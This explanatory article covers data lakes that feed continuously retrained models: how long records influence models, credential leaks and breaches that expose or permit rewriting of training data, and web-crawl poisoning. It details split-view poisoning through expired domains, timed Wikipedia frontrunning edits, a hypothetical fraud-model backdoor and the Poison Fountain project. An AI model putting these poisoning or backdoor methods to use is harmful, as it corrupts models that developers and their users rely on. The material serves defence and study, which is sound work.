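# Data lakes that continuously feed machine learning: access, poisoning, stale data and retention

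## How a data lake feeds a model that is retrained again and again

A data lake is a large central store in which an organisation keeps raw and processed data for many uses. It usually sits in cloud object storage, a service such as Amazon S3 that stores whole files under names. Analysts use the lake to produce reports, and engineers use it to train machine learning models. Many of those models go out of date, so the organisation retrains them every week or every night on the data in the lake at that time, a practice known as continuous training. A record that enters the lake today can therefore affect a model's output tomorrow and may continue to do so for months.

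James Dixon, then chief technology officer of the software company Pentaho, introduced the name "data lake" in 2010 to mark a contrast with smaller stores of selected, cleaned data. Two older kinds of system help to explain the term. *Data Architectures and their Technical Requirements (DATER)* (Hoseini, Quix and Decker, 2026) describes a database management system as one that lets programs define, query and change structured data, and that typically keeps the data consistent as they do. A shop might keep its list of open orders in one. A data warehouse, which became a standard tool in the 1990s, gathers data from many such systems for analysis. Overnight jobs extract the data, transform it to fit a structure that the designers chose in advance, and only then load it, an approach called schema-on-write.

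Unlike a warehouse, a data lake stores data first and leaves its structure to be decided by whoever reads it later. *Data Lakes* (Hai, Koutras and colleagues, 2021) describes a lake as a repository that holds raw data in its original formats behind a common access interface. This design makes new sources easy to add, but it also removes the step at which someone had to look at the data. According to *What is a Data Lake?*, an introductory page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the main challenge of the design is that the lake stores raw data "with no oversight of the contents". A warehouse's loading job would reject a malformed row, though it would still accept a false one that was well formed.

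### One payment's path through the store

An imaginary payment processor handles an $80 card payment to an online shop on 1 March. The processor keeps a data lake and retrains its fraud model every night. Most of the details below come from Stripe, a payments company that sells a fraud-detection product named Radar.

Collection begins before the payment completes. Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and reaches a decision in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. The buyer supplies some of those characteristics, such as an e-mail address, so a thief with a stolen card supplies part of the record that will later train the model. In the service that Stripe's *custom fraud models* describes, the merchant also sends extra metadata about its business, which Stripe uses to train a model and retrain it as fraud patterns change.

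The processor's software then writes the event to the lake unchanged. From this point, any person or program with a suitable credential can write to the storage, including engineers, automated jobs, and anyone who has found or stolen a key. Scheduled jobs next read the raw files, drop duplicates, convert currencies, compute quantities such as the number of payments on this card in the past day, and write the cleaned records to a second table. Anyone who can edit the code for these jobs can alter every cleaned record at once without changing the raw files.

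The model also needs a label for each past payment, fraud or genuine, and these labels come late and mostly from outside the company. One of the most common in online retail is the chargeback, in which the card's bank takes the money back from the merchant. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) attributes the delay to the cardholder, who first has to notice the misuse and complain. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, card networks typically allow 120 days for this, and for a holiday or a concert ticket the period generally starts on the day of the event. The merchant then usually has 7 to 21 days to answer, and the bank has 60 to 75 days to decide. In rare cases, the bank later reverses a decision against the merchant.

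Quicker signals exist, but they are less certain. Banks send early warnings about payments they suspect are fraudulent, and about 40% of Visa and Mastercard warnings turn into fraud disputes if the merchant does not refund the payment. A merchant can also refund a payment and mark it as fraudulent, and Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* confirms that the models respond to this feedback. The labels therefore come from cardholders, banks and merchants, none of whom work for the processor. Suppose the cardholder in the example complains on 20 April, fifty days after the payment.

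If the model had blocked the payment, the payment would never have received a label, because a blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this "endogenous censoring", meaning that the model's own decisions determine which labels are available for training later models. By default, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more on a scale that ends at 99. Stripe modifies the reported score on a small subset of payments, partly to obtain data for later models.

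Before training starts, the pipeline has to fix which version of the data it will use, because the table keeps changing while the job runs. A table format, such as Delta Lake or Apache Iceberg, records which of the lake's files make up a table at each moment. The *Iceberg Table Spec* defines a snapshot as the state of a table at some point in time, including its full set of data files. Writers don't edit existing files. They add new ones and replace the table's metadata in a single step, so a training job that began on yesterday's snapshot keeps reading yesterday's data. When the label on the 1 March payment changes, the table gains a new version and the old one stays readable for a while. *Work with table history*, from Databricks, which sells a data lake platform, gives default retention periods of seven days for data files that the current version no longer uses and thirty days for the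 log of changes. With those settings, an engineer can recover the exact data behind last week's model but not last quarter's. Anyone with permission to commit to the table can create the snapshot that the next training run uses.

A system at Meta illustrates training, evaluation and deployment more fully, although it predicts computing speed rather than fraud. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that estimates how fast a job will run on each type of hardware and ranks the types by speed per unit cost. Every night a pipeline trains the service's model on the previous 30 days of completed jobs, about 750,000 records, and tests it on the next day's jobs, which are not in the training data. The pipeline then writes the model to a fixed, versioned file and moves a pointer to it, and the production software loads the file the pointer names. New jobs then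 run, often on the hardware the model ranked highest, and their measured speeds go into the store for the following night's training. At these stages the writers are the people and programs that can change the training code, choose the test data or move the pointer. A writer who controls only the pointer can still replace the model without altering any data.

Meta's pipeline can use a job's true speed as a label as soon as the job ends, but the fraud model has almost no labels for yesterday's payments. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between a decision and its label the "blind period", and reports that payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more when they evaluate it. Large processors also run a candidate model beside the live one before promoting it. Stripe, by contrast, said in an announcement carried by Finextra,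 *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, that it trains and evaluates new models daily. Daily evaluation of fraud models has to use older payments or labels that are still incomplete.

### Schedules, live updates and continual learning

Both Meta and Stripe retrain on a schedule. An alternative is to update the existing model within minutes or hours, as events arrive. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) compares the two approaches for fraud detection, with one model that learns record by record and another that retrains on batches. Live updating suits immediate feedback, such as a click on a video. For card fraud, the useful update frequency depends on how quickly labels arrive. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a real detection system, investigators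 had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards an hour after the first fraud and 30% after a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days. A model that updated every hour would therefore be learning mostly from payments whose status nobody yet knew.

People often confuse continuous training with continual learning, which is a research field. The field's central problem is that a neural network trained on new data tends to lose what it learned from old data. Researchers look for ways to prevent this, often assuming that the old data is no longer available. A company with a data lake usually still has the old data, so it can train on old and new data together, but it has to choose how far back to go.

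### How long one record matters

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training from scratch builds each new model from untrained weights, using only the currently selected data. A warm start begins with the previous model's weights, which the pipeline loads from a saved copy called a checkpoint. Warm starts save computing time, and they save more as the amount of data grows. Stripe found that training time rises in proportion to the size of the training set. It tried ten times as many transactions only after a redesign had cut training time by over 85%, to less than two hours.

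Suppose that the processor trains from scratch each night on a rolling window of the latest 90 days of payments. The payment of 1 March then takes part in about 90 training runs, the last of them on 29 May, and the model of 30 May is trained without it. With a window of W days and a run every s days, a record takes part in roughly W/s runs. Less frequent retraining therefore reduces the number of models a record affects, but it doesn't shorten the period in which the record is used. With weekly retraining on the same window, the payment would take part in about 13 runs, still spread over about three months.

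Late labels complicate this. If the processor counts every undisputed payment as genuine, the 1 March payment goes into 50 runs with the wrong label and 40 with the right one, even without an attacker. The processor could instead wait 120 days for disputes before using a payment, but then its newest training example would be four months old. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a compromise that combines recent feedback from investigators with older payments whose labels have had time to arrive, and refits a classifier daily on a sliding window of labelled samples.

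With a warm start, the record has no clean date of exit. As a simplification, let each run keep a share ρ of the old weights and take the rest from a fit to the current window:

w(t) = ρ · w(t−1) + (1 − ρ) · fit(window at t)

Once the payment has left the window, its remaining contribution is multiplied by ρ at every run, so a fraction ρ^k is left after k runs. After 30 runs, about 4% remains if ρ = 0.9 and about 74% if ρ = 0.99. Real neural networks do not blend old and new this evenly. Further training may wipe out one learned behaviour and barely affect another, so the formula gives the general shape of the decay but cannot predict any particular case.

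Even training from scratch removes only the old model's weights, not its effects on the stored data. If a bad record led one model to overestimate the risk from a certain kind of buyer, that model will have blocked some of those buyers. Their unlabelled payments stay in the store and can still fall inside the training window after the bad record has left it.

The rolling window determines which records each training run uses, while the retention period determines how long records stay in the store, whether or not any model still uses them. Askari and colleagues had to account for both, so their pipeline counts its 30 days back from the date of each run. If they had written a fixed calendar date into the settings, the table would eventually have deleted the records from that period, and the nightly job would have found nothing to train on. Retention also has to cover the wait for labels. If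 the processor waits 120 days and then trains on 90 days' worth of payments, it must keep each payment for at least 210 days. The pipeline sets no upper limit on retention. A company can train on 90 days of data and store ten years of it, and most of what a thief could copy from the lake would then be irrelevant to the current model. A warm-started model can also still carry the influence of a record that is gone from the store.

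### What can go wrong

Poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data to alter what a model learns. A fraud ring might make hundreds of small purchases in a recognisable pattern and dispute none of them, so that later models score the pattern as safe. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A fraud model with a backdoor might approve any payment whose delivery address includes an unusual string but score everything else normally, so a test on ordinary payments would not reveal the backdoor.

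Drift can happen without an attacker. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes drift as change in the statistical properties of a system's input data and calls the resulting decline natural and expected. Solozobov distinguishes three kinds of drift. The inputs may change, as when more customers pay by phone. The overall share of fraud may rise. Or the relation between inputs and answers may change, so that payments that used to be harmless are now often fraudulent, although they look the same. In tests on about 590,000 transactions, Solozobov's monitors, which worked without labels, detected every case of drift in the inputs but missed the kind that left the inputs unchanged.

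Stale data is training data that no longer describes the conditions in which the model is used. A stale record can still be accurate. The 1 March payment, for example, was a fraud of the kind common that spring. Lineage is a record of where each piece of data came from, how it was changed and which models used it. The lineage of the 1 March payment would have to include the raw event, the version of the cleaning code, both labels and about 90 models.

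*Securing Data Lakes in a Data Centric World* (Murphy and Forbes, 2022) lists breaches, poisoning and drift among the dangers to a data lake. A lake that repeatedly feeds a model can fail in four ways. Outsiders may gain access to the data (exposure). Someone may add harmful records or change existing ones (tampering). The data may age until it misleads the model. The organisation may also keep records too long or delete them too soon.

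## Leaked credentials that let outsiders read or rewrite training data

A cloud storage service gives access to anyone who presents a valid credential, such as a password, an access key or a signed web link. It usually cannot distinguish an employee from a stranger who has found the same credential. A leaked credential that permits reading lets strangers copy the data, and one that also permits writing lets them change the records that the next model will learn from.

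### A download link that opened 38 terabytes

In June 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz were searching the internet for misconfigured storage when they found a GitHub page run by Microsoft's AI research division. The division offered free image-recognition models there through a download link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Among them were backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

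The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string in the web address that lists what the holder may do and carries a cryptographic signature made with the storage account's master key. When someone opens the link, Azure checks the signature and applies the listed terms. The link's creator decides whether it covers one file, a container (a named group of files) or the entire account. The creator also sets the permissions, from read-only to full control, and can choose an expiry date as far in the future as they like. Microsoft's link gave full control of the entire account, so anyone who had it could read, overwrite or delete files.

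The research team first published the link on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after the link lapsed, its expiry date was extended to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated the link two days later, almost three years after it first appeared. Under the original expiry date, the exposure would have lasted about fourteen and a half months.

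The account would have looked private to an administrator who inspected it during those years. Azure keeps no record that this type of link exists, because the user's own browser fetches the master key and signs the token. An administrator who does learn of the link can cancel it only by replacing the master key, which also disables every other link signed with that key.

Microsoft (2023) explained that its own scanner, which regularly rescans the full history of its public code, had detected the link, but that the finding was mistakenly marked as a false positive. A second scanner, which GitHub runs on public code, looked for SAS links that led to certain kinds of sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. After the incident, Microsoft widened that check to any SAS link whose permissions or expiry date looked excessive.

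Microsoft reported that the exposed information concerned two former employees and their workstations, that no customer data was involved and that no other internal service was at risk. These assurances mostly concern what an outsider could have read. Microsoft did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link, or whether it had checked the model files for changes. A late check would have been difficult without the right logs, because Azure records individual uses of SAS links only if the owner has turned on logging for that account, and its default usage statistics go back 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was public.

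Wiz was especially concerned about the permission to overwrite. The models were in a format based on pickle, a way of saving Python data that can run code when the file is opened. An attacker could have put malicious code into the models, and people who followed Microsoft's download instructions would have run it. In a data lake, an attacker with the same permission could make a less conspicuous change, such as swapping some labels in a training file.

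### How retention affects theft and tampering

Suppose the payment processor from the previous section, which trains on the latest 90 days of payments, stores ten years of them. A stranger with a read-only key can copy all ten years, and each extra year the company stores adds to what can be stolen. The theft harms the people in the records, and the company can't undo it, because revoking the key doesn't delete the copy. Copying 38 terabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes only about three and a half days.

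An outsider with a write key can do damage through the model by altering its training data. If the intruder relabels some frauds as genuine, the model will learn from the false labels in that night's training run without further action from the intruder. Only changes to payments inside the training window affect the model, and at a steady volume those payments make up about 2.5% of the store. A change affects more training runs if the intruder makes it soon after the payment arrives.

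Deleting old data therefore greatly reduces what a thief can copy, but it does little to prevent rewriting, because the records most worth altering are the recent ones that the company has to keep. The old records become a target again if the company starts training on its full history.

Full control also lets attackers delete data. *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an 18-hour intrusion in which attackers took over Azure identities that belonged to software rather than people, and deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted. A ten-year retention policy does not protect against this unless a backup exists under a different credential.

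### Working keys inside public datasets

The Microsoft link was a credential that led to a store of data, but credentials also turn up inside the data itself. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of the public datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and training data. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, scanned 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

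The company's scanner, TruffleHog, looks for strings formatted like a known type of credential and tests each one with the service that issued it. It tests an Amazon key by requesting only the identity of the account the key belongs to. The researchers estimated what the keys could open from figures such as the size of a database, without reading its rows or listing the files in a storage bucket.

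Of the working credentials, 787 were tokens for Hugging Face itself. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation's account. Someone who stole such a token could replace a dataset that its owner maintains, and anyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would train on the replacement. Most of the tokens had leaked elsewhere and reached the datasets when someone collected web pages or code in bulk, but the owners of 63 had published them by accident. One of those owners administered several organisations that publish pretraining data, the very large text collections that language models first learn from.

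The count is probably incomplete. Ayrey describes the scan as covering every public dataset, but it finished cleanly on only about 670,000 of some 815,000 repositories. The scanner also misses some keys in the files it reads. An earlier Truffle scan found roughly 12,000 live keys in an archive of web pages, and SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, noted that this total was only an estimate, partly because the tool misses keys with faulty formatting. However, a working key may open nothing of value. Many of the 8,594 database logins in the newer scan seem to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median MongoDB database among them held 2.8 megabytes.

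Truffle Security also has a commercial reason to publicise large numbers, since it sells tools for finding and managing leaked credentials. Intel Capital, an investor in the company, promotes that business in *Truffle Security Raises $25 Million Series B to Expand NHI Security*. The test for whether a key works is objective, though, and others can run a similar search because TruffleHog is open source, as Hugging Face noted when it adopted the scanner. How much damage the keys could do is less certain. Truffle withheld the names of the datasets and the key owners, which protects the owners but prevents outsiders from checking individual examples.

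Copying makes these leaks hard to clean up. About 44% of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset. In one case, a user pasted a key for Infura, a service for blockchain developers, into a ChatGPT conversation. The conversation was included in a public collection of chat logs, which other people used to build new datasets, and the key ended up in 1,131 of them. If one publisher deletes the record, the key remains in the other 1,130. It stays dangerous until its owner revokes it, no matter how long each dataset stays online.

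Hugging Face scans new public uploads and e-mails the publisher when it finds a working credential. It also automatically revokes leaked Hugging Face tokens for paying enterprise organisations. Ayrey attributes many of the keys that still work to publishers who were warned and did nothing.

### What stored chat logs contain

Companies that run AI services often store conversations, partly because they can later use the logs as training or test data. In October 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews reported an open Azure store belonging to 302.ai, a service that passes customers' requests to models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the store held 17.6 million files. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, each with the user's prompts, the model's answers, the times and the cost.

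Some users had typed in their dates of birth and home addresses. Other logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental, and they found no sign that criminals had downloaded the files.

Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models for other businesses, suffered two intrusions in October 2026 and described them more fully in November. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers took credentials, billing records and datasets. One affected customer was Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) states that the stolen data included transcripts of its users' AI chats, from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces. Most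 transcripts were not labelled with their author, but the content of a transcript can reveal who wrote it. Notion told affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised Notion by contract not to keep this data, and that Notion learned only during its investigation that Fireworks had kept it anyway. Customers have few ways to test a promise of zero retention before a breach. In its own bulletin, however, Fireworks stressed that its model-serving products store nothing by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts, according to the summary by 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Notion deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November, but the attackers had already been inside.

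Another Fireworks customer, the coding-tool company Cursor, had given Fireworks a key to one of Cursor's storage buckets. The bucket held records of what Cursor's coding agents had done, and some of those records still contained credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how reading these credentials led to a tampered copy of an extension for Claude Code, a programming assistant, in the store where Cursor's users get add-ons. Chat and agent logs are especially likely to contain credentials because people paste in working keys when they ask for help with code.

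Researchers at the security company Dragos tested whether strangers use leaked credentials. Between July and November 2026, they sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and planted decoy credentials in the prompts. These decoys alert their owner when someone tries to use them. Third parties used some of the decoy Amazon credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

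Nobody has reported altered training data in any of these cases. Attackers changed software at Cursor and in a separate incident described in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), where an unrevoked key led to a malicious release of a programming package. Hugging Face looked for tampering after attackers broke into its systems in July 2026 and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets. Nobody has published a comparable check for the Microsoft account or the hundreds of Hugging Face tokens in the Truffle scan, so the absence of reports there is weaker evidence that the data was unaltered.

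### Table permissions and the files underneath

Most data lakes offer finer controls than a single key that opens all the data. A catalogue, a service that lists the lake's tables, also stores rules about who may use each one. The query engine, the software that reads the files and computes answers to analysts' queries, looks up these rules before it responds.

A table-level rule determines whether the analyst can use the payments table. A row-level rule adds a condition to every query, so an analyst in the German office might see only payments where the country is Germany. A column-level rule hides or masks a field, for instance by showing only the last four digits of a card number.

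The stored files usually contain every row and column. The engine opens them with its own powerful credential, removes what the analyst isn't allowed to see and returns the rest. Someone who has a key to the files can skip the engine and download them whole, so none of the table's rules apply. Only the engine and a few tightly controlled jobs should therefore hold keys to the storage.

An intruder who can write directly to the files can also corrupt past snapshots of a table. Successive snapshots share most of their files, so if the intruder replaces a file under the same name, every snapshot that lists it may return the altered records, including snapshots from before the intrusion. Restoring last week's version of the table would then not repair the damage. To guard against this, the storage service itself has to keep earlier versions of each file or refuse overwrites for a set period.

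In October 2026, attackers reached companies' stored files through Qubole, a platform that processes data inside its customers' Amazon accounts. Each customer had created a role, a set of permissions that Qubole's account could take on to work there. According to *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), an intruder obtained credentials from an Amazon account associated with Qubole and used them to take on these roles at several companies. The intruder listed the storage buckets that each role could reach and downloaded files from them, sometimes copying whole buckets in one session.

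Most of the roles were no longer in use, but the customers had never removed them. Amazon's standard log recorded the intruder's arrival and the listing of the buckets, but not the reading of individual files, which customers have to pay to log separately. It also omits overwrites of individual files, so a company without the extra logging could struggle to tell which training records an intruder had changed.

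### Short-lived credentials and separate roles

After its own leak, Microsoft advised limiting each SAS link to the fewest files and permissions the task needs, and having it expire within an hour. A thief could still do some harm in an hour, though much less than in three years. On a one-gigabit connection, they could copy about 450 gigabytes, or a little over 1% of the 38 terabytes in the Microsoft account.

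In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) traced two keys stolen from companies that host AI tools. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of its reported theft. Heavy use of one key began only about four days later and reached roughly 800,000 requests in thirty hours. These keys gave access to models rather than stored data, but a one-hour expiry would have stopped nearly all of the abuse.

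The Qubole case showed that short expiry doesn't keep an intruder out if they can request new credentials. The intruder's credentials for the customers' accounts were temporary, as Amazon's role system requires, but the permission to request more was permanent. An organisation therefore has to review who can obtain credentials as well as how long each one lasts, and remove roles that nobody uses.

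It can also limit what each credential can do by separating the jobs that feed the model. The payment processor might separate them as follows.

| Job | Can read | Can write | What a thief could do with its credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest: receives new payments | Nothing | New raw files | Add false payments, but not see or change old ones |
| Curation: cleans and labels payments | Raw files | Cleaned tables | Copy all the raw data and alter any cleaned record |
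| Training: builds the nightly model | One chosen snapshot | New checkpoints | Copy 90 days of payments or plant a false checkpoint |

A leak of the curation job's credentials would still be the most dangerous, and the processor could require a second engineer to approve any change to that job's code. The ingest job may need an extra setting to restrict it to adding new files, because on some storage services permission to add a file includes permission to overwrite one of the same name. The arrangement also does not protect against false records that customers or merchants submit through the normal route, without a stolen key.

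### The cost to researchers

Researchers often object that such controls slow them down, and they have a point. Someone exploring data for a new model cannot know in advance which columns will be useful, and a request that takes a week to approve may delay an experiment that takes an afternoon. Short expiry dates can also cause failures. The Microsoft link received its thirty-year extension the day after it expired, which suggests that downloads had stopped working and someone wanted to prevent a repeat.

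Yet very little of the access in that case served research. People who wanted the models needed to read a few files, not overwrite them or open anyone's backups. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything an organisation shares with outsiders. If that account holds only public files and its link is read-only, the link can last for years without much risk.

Inside the company, researchers can have broad access to a copy of the data with names and card numbers removed, and a private area for their results. Software can renew their hourly credentials in the background. Delays are harder to avoid when the work needs identifiable records, for example to find out why a model blocked a particular customer, because somebody has to approve the request.

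## Poisoned web pages collected by repeated crawling

An outsider can put false records into a data lake without a stolen key if the lake's owner collects data from the public web. The owner collects it with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves whatever each site's owner has put there. Organisations that train language or image models often fill their lakes this way and crawl again when they want newer data.

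Researchers had shown before 2023 that poisoning a tiny share of the training data can change what a model does, but their experiments usually began with the attacker's records already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the records could get there, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. Both are possible because the version of a page that a person checks can differ from the version that a crawler saves.

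### Image collections with addresses for sale

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with text, contains about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the collection must run a program that visits every address and downloads whatever is there at the time, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list.

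A domain name, such as example.org, expires if its holder stops paying for it, and someone else can then register it. The new holder decides which picture appears at the old address, and anyone who then downloads the collection gets that picture with the original caption. In this attack, called split-view poisoning, the attacker cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten collections. In 2022 they looked up every listed domain twice from each of two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and at what price. The results for six of the collections follow.

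| Collection | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Minimum share controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

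Older lists generally have more expired domains, but a new list can have them too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and some of the earliest addresses had expired before it was published. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Earlier experiments had planted errors in models by poisoning that share of the training data or less.

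To find out whether anyone still downloaded from these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each collection, answered every image request with a "not found" error and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned.

To test the effect on a model, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 captions that contained the word and replaced all their pictures with one unrelated image. A model trained on the altered copy gave the image the wrong label for 60% of the targets, although 1,000 images make up 0.00025% of the collection. A similar test tried to make a filter for sexual content flag harmless pictures, and it worked for 90% of them.

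Carlini and colleagues measured the expired domains, their prices, the downloads and the effect of poisoning on their own model. From this they inferred that a real attacker could have poisoned other people's models. They also looked for past attacks by searching for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could compare only a numerical summary of each original picture there, so they might have missed a subtle alteration.

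### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes. Model developers usually train on full snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a false edit is on a page when the copying program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site soon afterward. Frontrunning means timing an edit to exploit this.

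Carlini and colleagues found that copying the English Wikipedia into a snapshot took nearly a day and followed a regular order, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied. They also used 18 months of edit history to estimate how long bad edits survive, and found that about 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit. From these two measurements, they calculated that if an attacker made one well-timed false edit to every article, about 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot.

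Nobody made these edits, and nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia this way in practice, because the site would block an account that changed thousands of articles. The figure is more useful as a rough, conservative estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The rate was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, reaching 25.3% in one. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

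Regular snapshots also give an attacker more chances. With 24 snapshots a year and a 6.5% chance each time, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.935^24, or about 80%. This assumes the attempts are independent, but in practice editors would start to watch an article that someone kept vandalising. A lake that replaces its copy of Wikipedia with each new snapshot would lose the false text within three weeks, unless the attacker succeeded again. If the lake keeps every snapshot and models are trained on all of them, the false text remains in the training data.

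### Hashes against honest updates

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the collections, including Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, added a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single pixel changes the hash. A download program can hash each image it receives and discard any that don't match. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

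The hash check can discard a lot of good data. The researchers compared their saved copies of the original 2018 images in Conceptual Captions 3M with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals, so the check would have rejected the other 1.8 million. Most of those changes were probably harmless, such as resized images, since the search for attacks in the same collection had found only one suspicious domain. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would save many of these images, but an attacker can design an image to pass it.

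The paper's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard protections are missing, so it exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked those protections. This is partly because checking hashes discards data. LAION's maintainers made their hashes optional because, according to the researchers, many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three more collections appeared after the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

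Someone who downloads a fixed collection can accept this loss once. The operator of a lake that recrawls the web faces the same choice at each visit, because the crawler goes back to pages that may have changed. Suppose a company crawls a news site every month. In February, it can use the January hash to detect that an article is different, but not to tell whether an editor corrected a mistake or a new owner replaced the text. The company must either train on the old version or trust whoever controls the address that day. A page that the crawler has never seen has no earlier hash to compare.

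The method Carlini and colleagues used to search for past attacks suggests a compromise. The company could accept changed pages from domains whose registration has not lapsed, and hold back those from newly registered domains. This would still hold back some honest sites, because the researchers found two domains whose owners had let the registration lapse and then renewed it.

Long retention helps here, although it increases the harm from theft. A company that saved the pictures in 2018 can train on its own copies in 2026, and anyone who has since bought the old domains can't alter those copies. But the company also takes on the storage costs and legal risks that led the publishers to share only addresses, and its copies still include any pictures that were already poisoned in 2018.

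### Random timing and delay

Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by copying its articles in a random order. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism. If the copying lasted 24 hours and the attacker couldn't predict the order, about 90% of false edits would miss the snapshot. The remaining 10% is higher than the original estimate of 6.5%, but only because that estimate used deliberately cautious timing assumptions. Random order barely affects how recent the data is. It offers less protection if the attacker keeps restoring the edit after editors remove it.

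Another option is to take the snapshot, wait, and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. A day's delay matters little for a model retrained monthly. The payment processor's wait for chargebacks improves data in much the same way, by allowing time for complaints to arrive.

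Waiting helps only if someone notices the problem. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of poisoning attack. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that the attacker had altered slightly and left correctly labelled. Most websites also have no volunteers to check them, and the buyer of an expired domain can leave a false page online for years.

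### Pages that people publish for crawlers to find

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used their methods. Since then, several groups have published material for AI systems to collect. In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that supplies faulty code for website owners to show to AI companies' crawlers, in the hope of damaging the models that train on it. Its members reportedly work at large US AI companies. It was not known how many websites had joined or whether any model had learned from the material. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* describes how the internet company Cloudflare also shows generated pages to unwanted crawlers, though its stated aim is to waste their computing time.

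A chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have learned it in training or found it in a live search. The data lake is involved only in training, where the claim becomes part of the model's weights and can persist until the developer trains a new version. In a live search, the chatbot takes the claim from a web page it finds while answering, so the operator can stop it by blocking the site.

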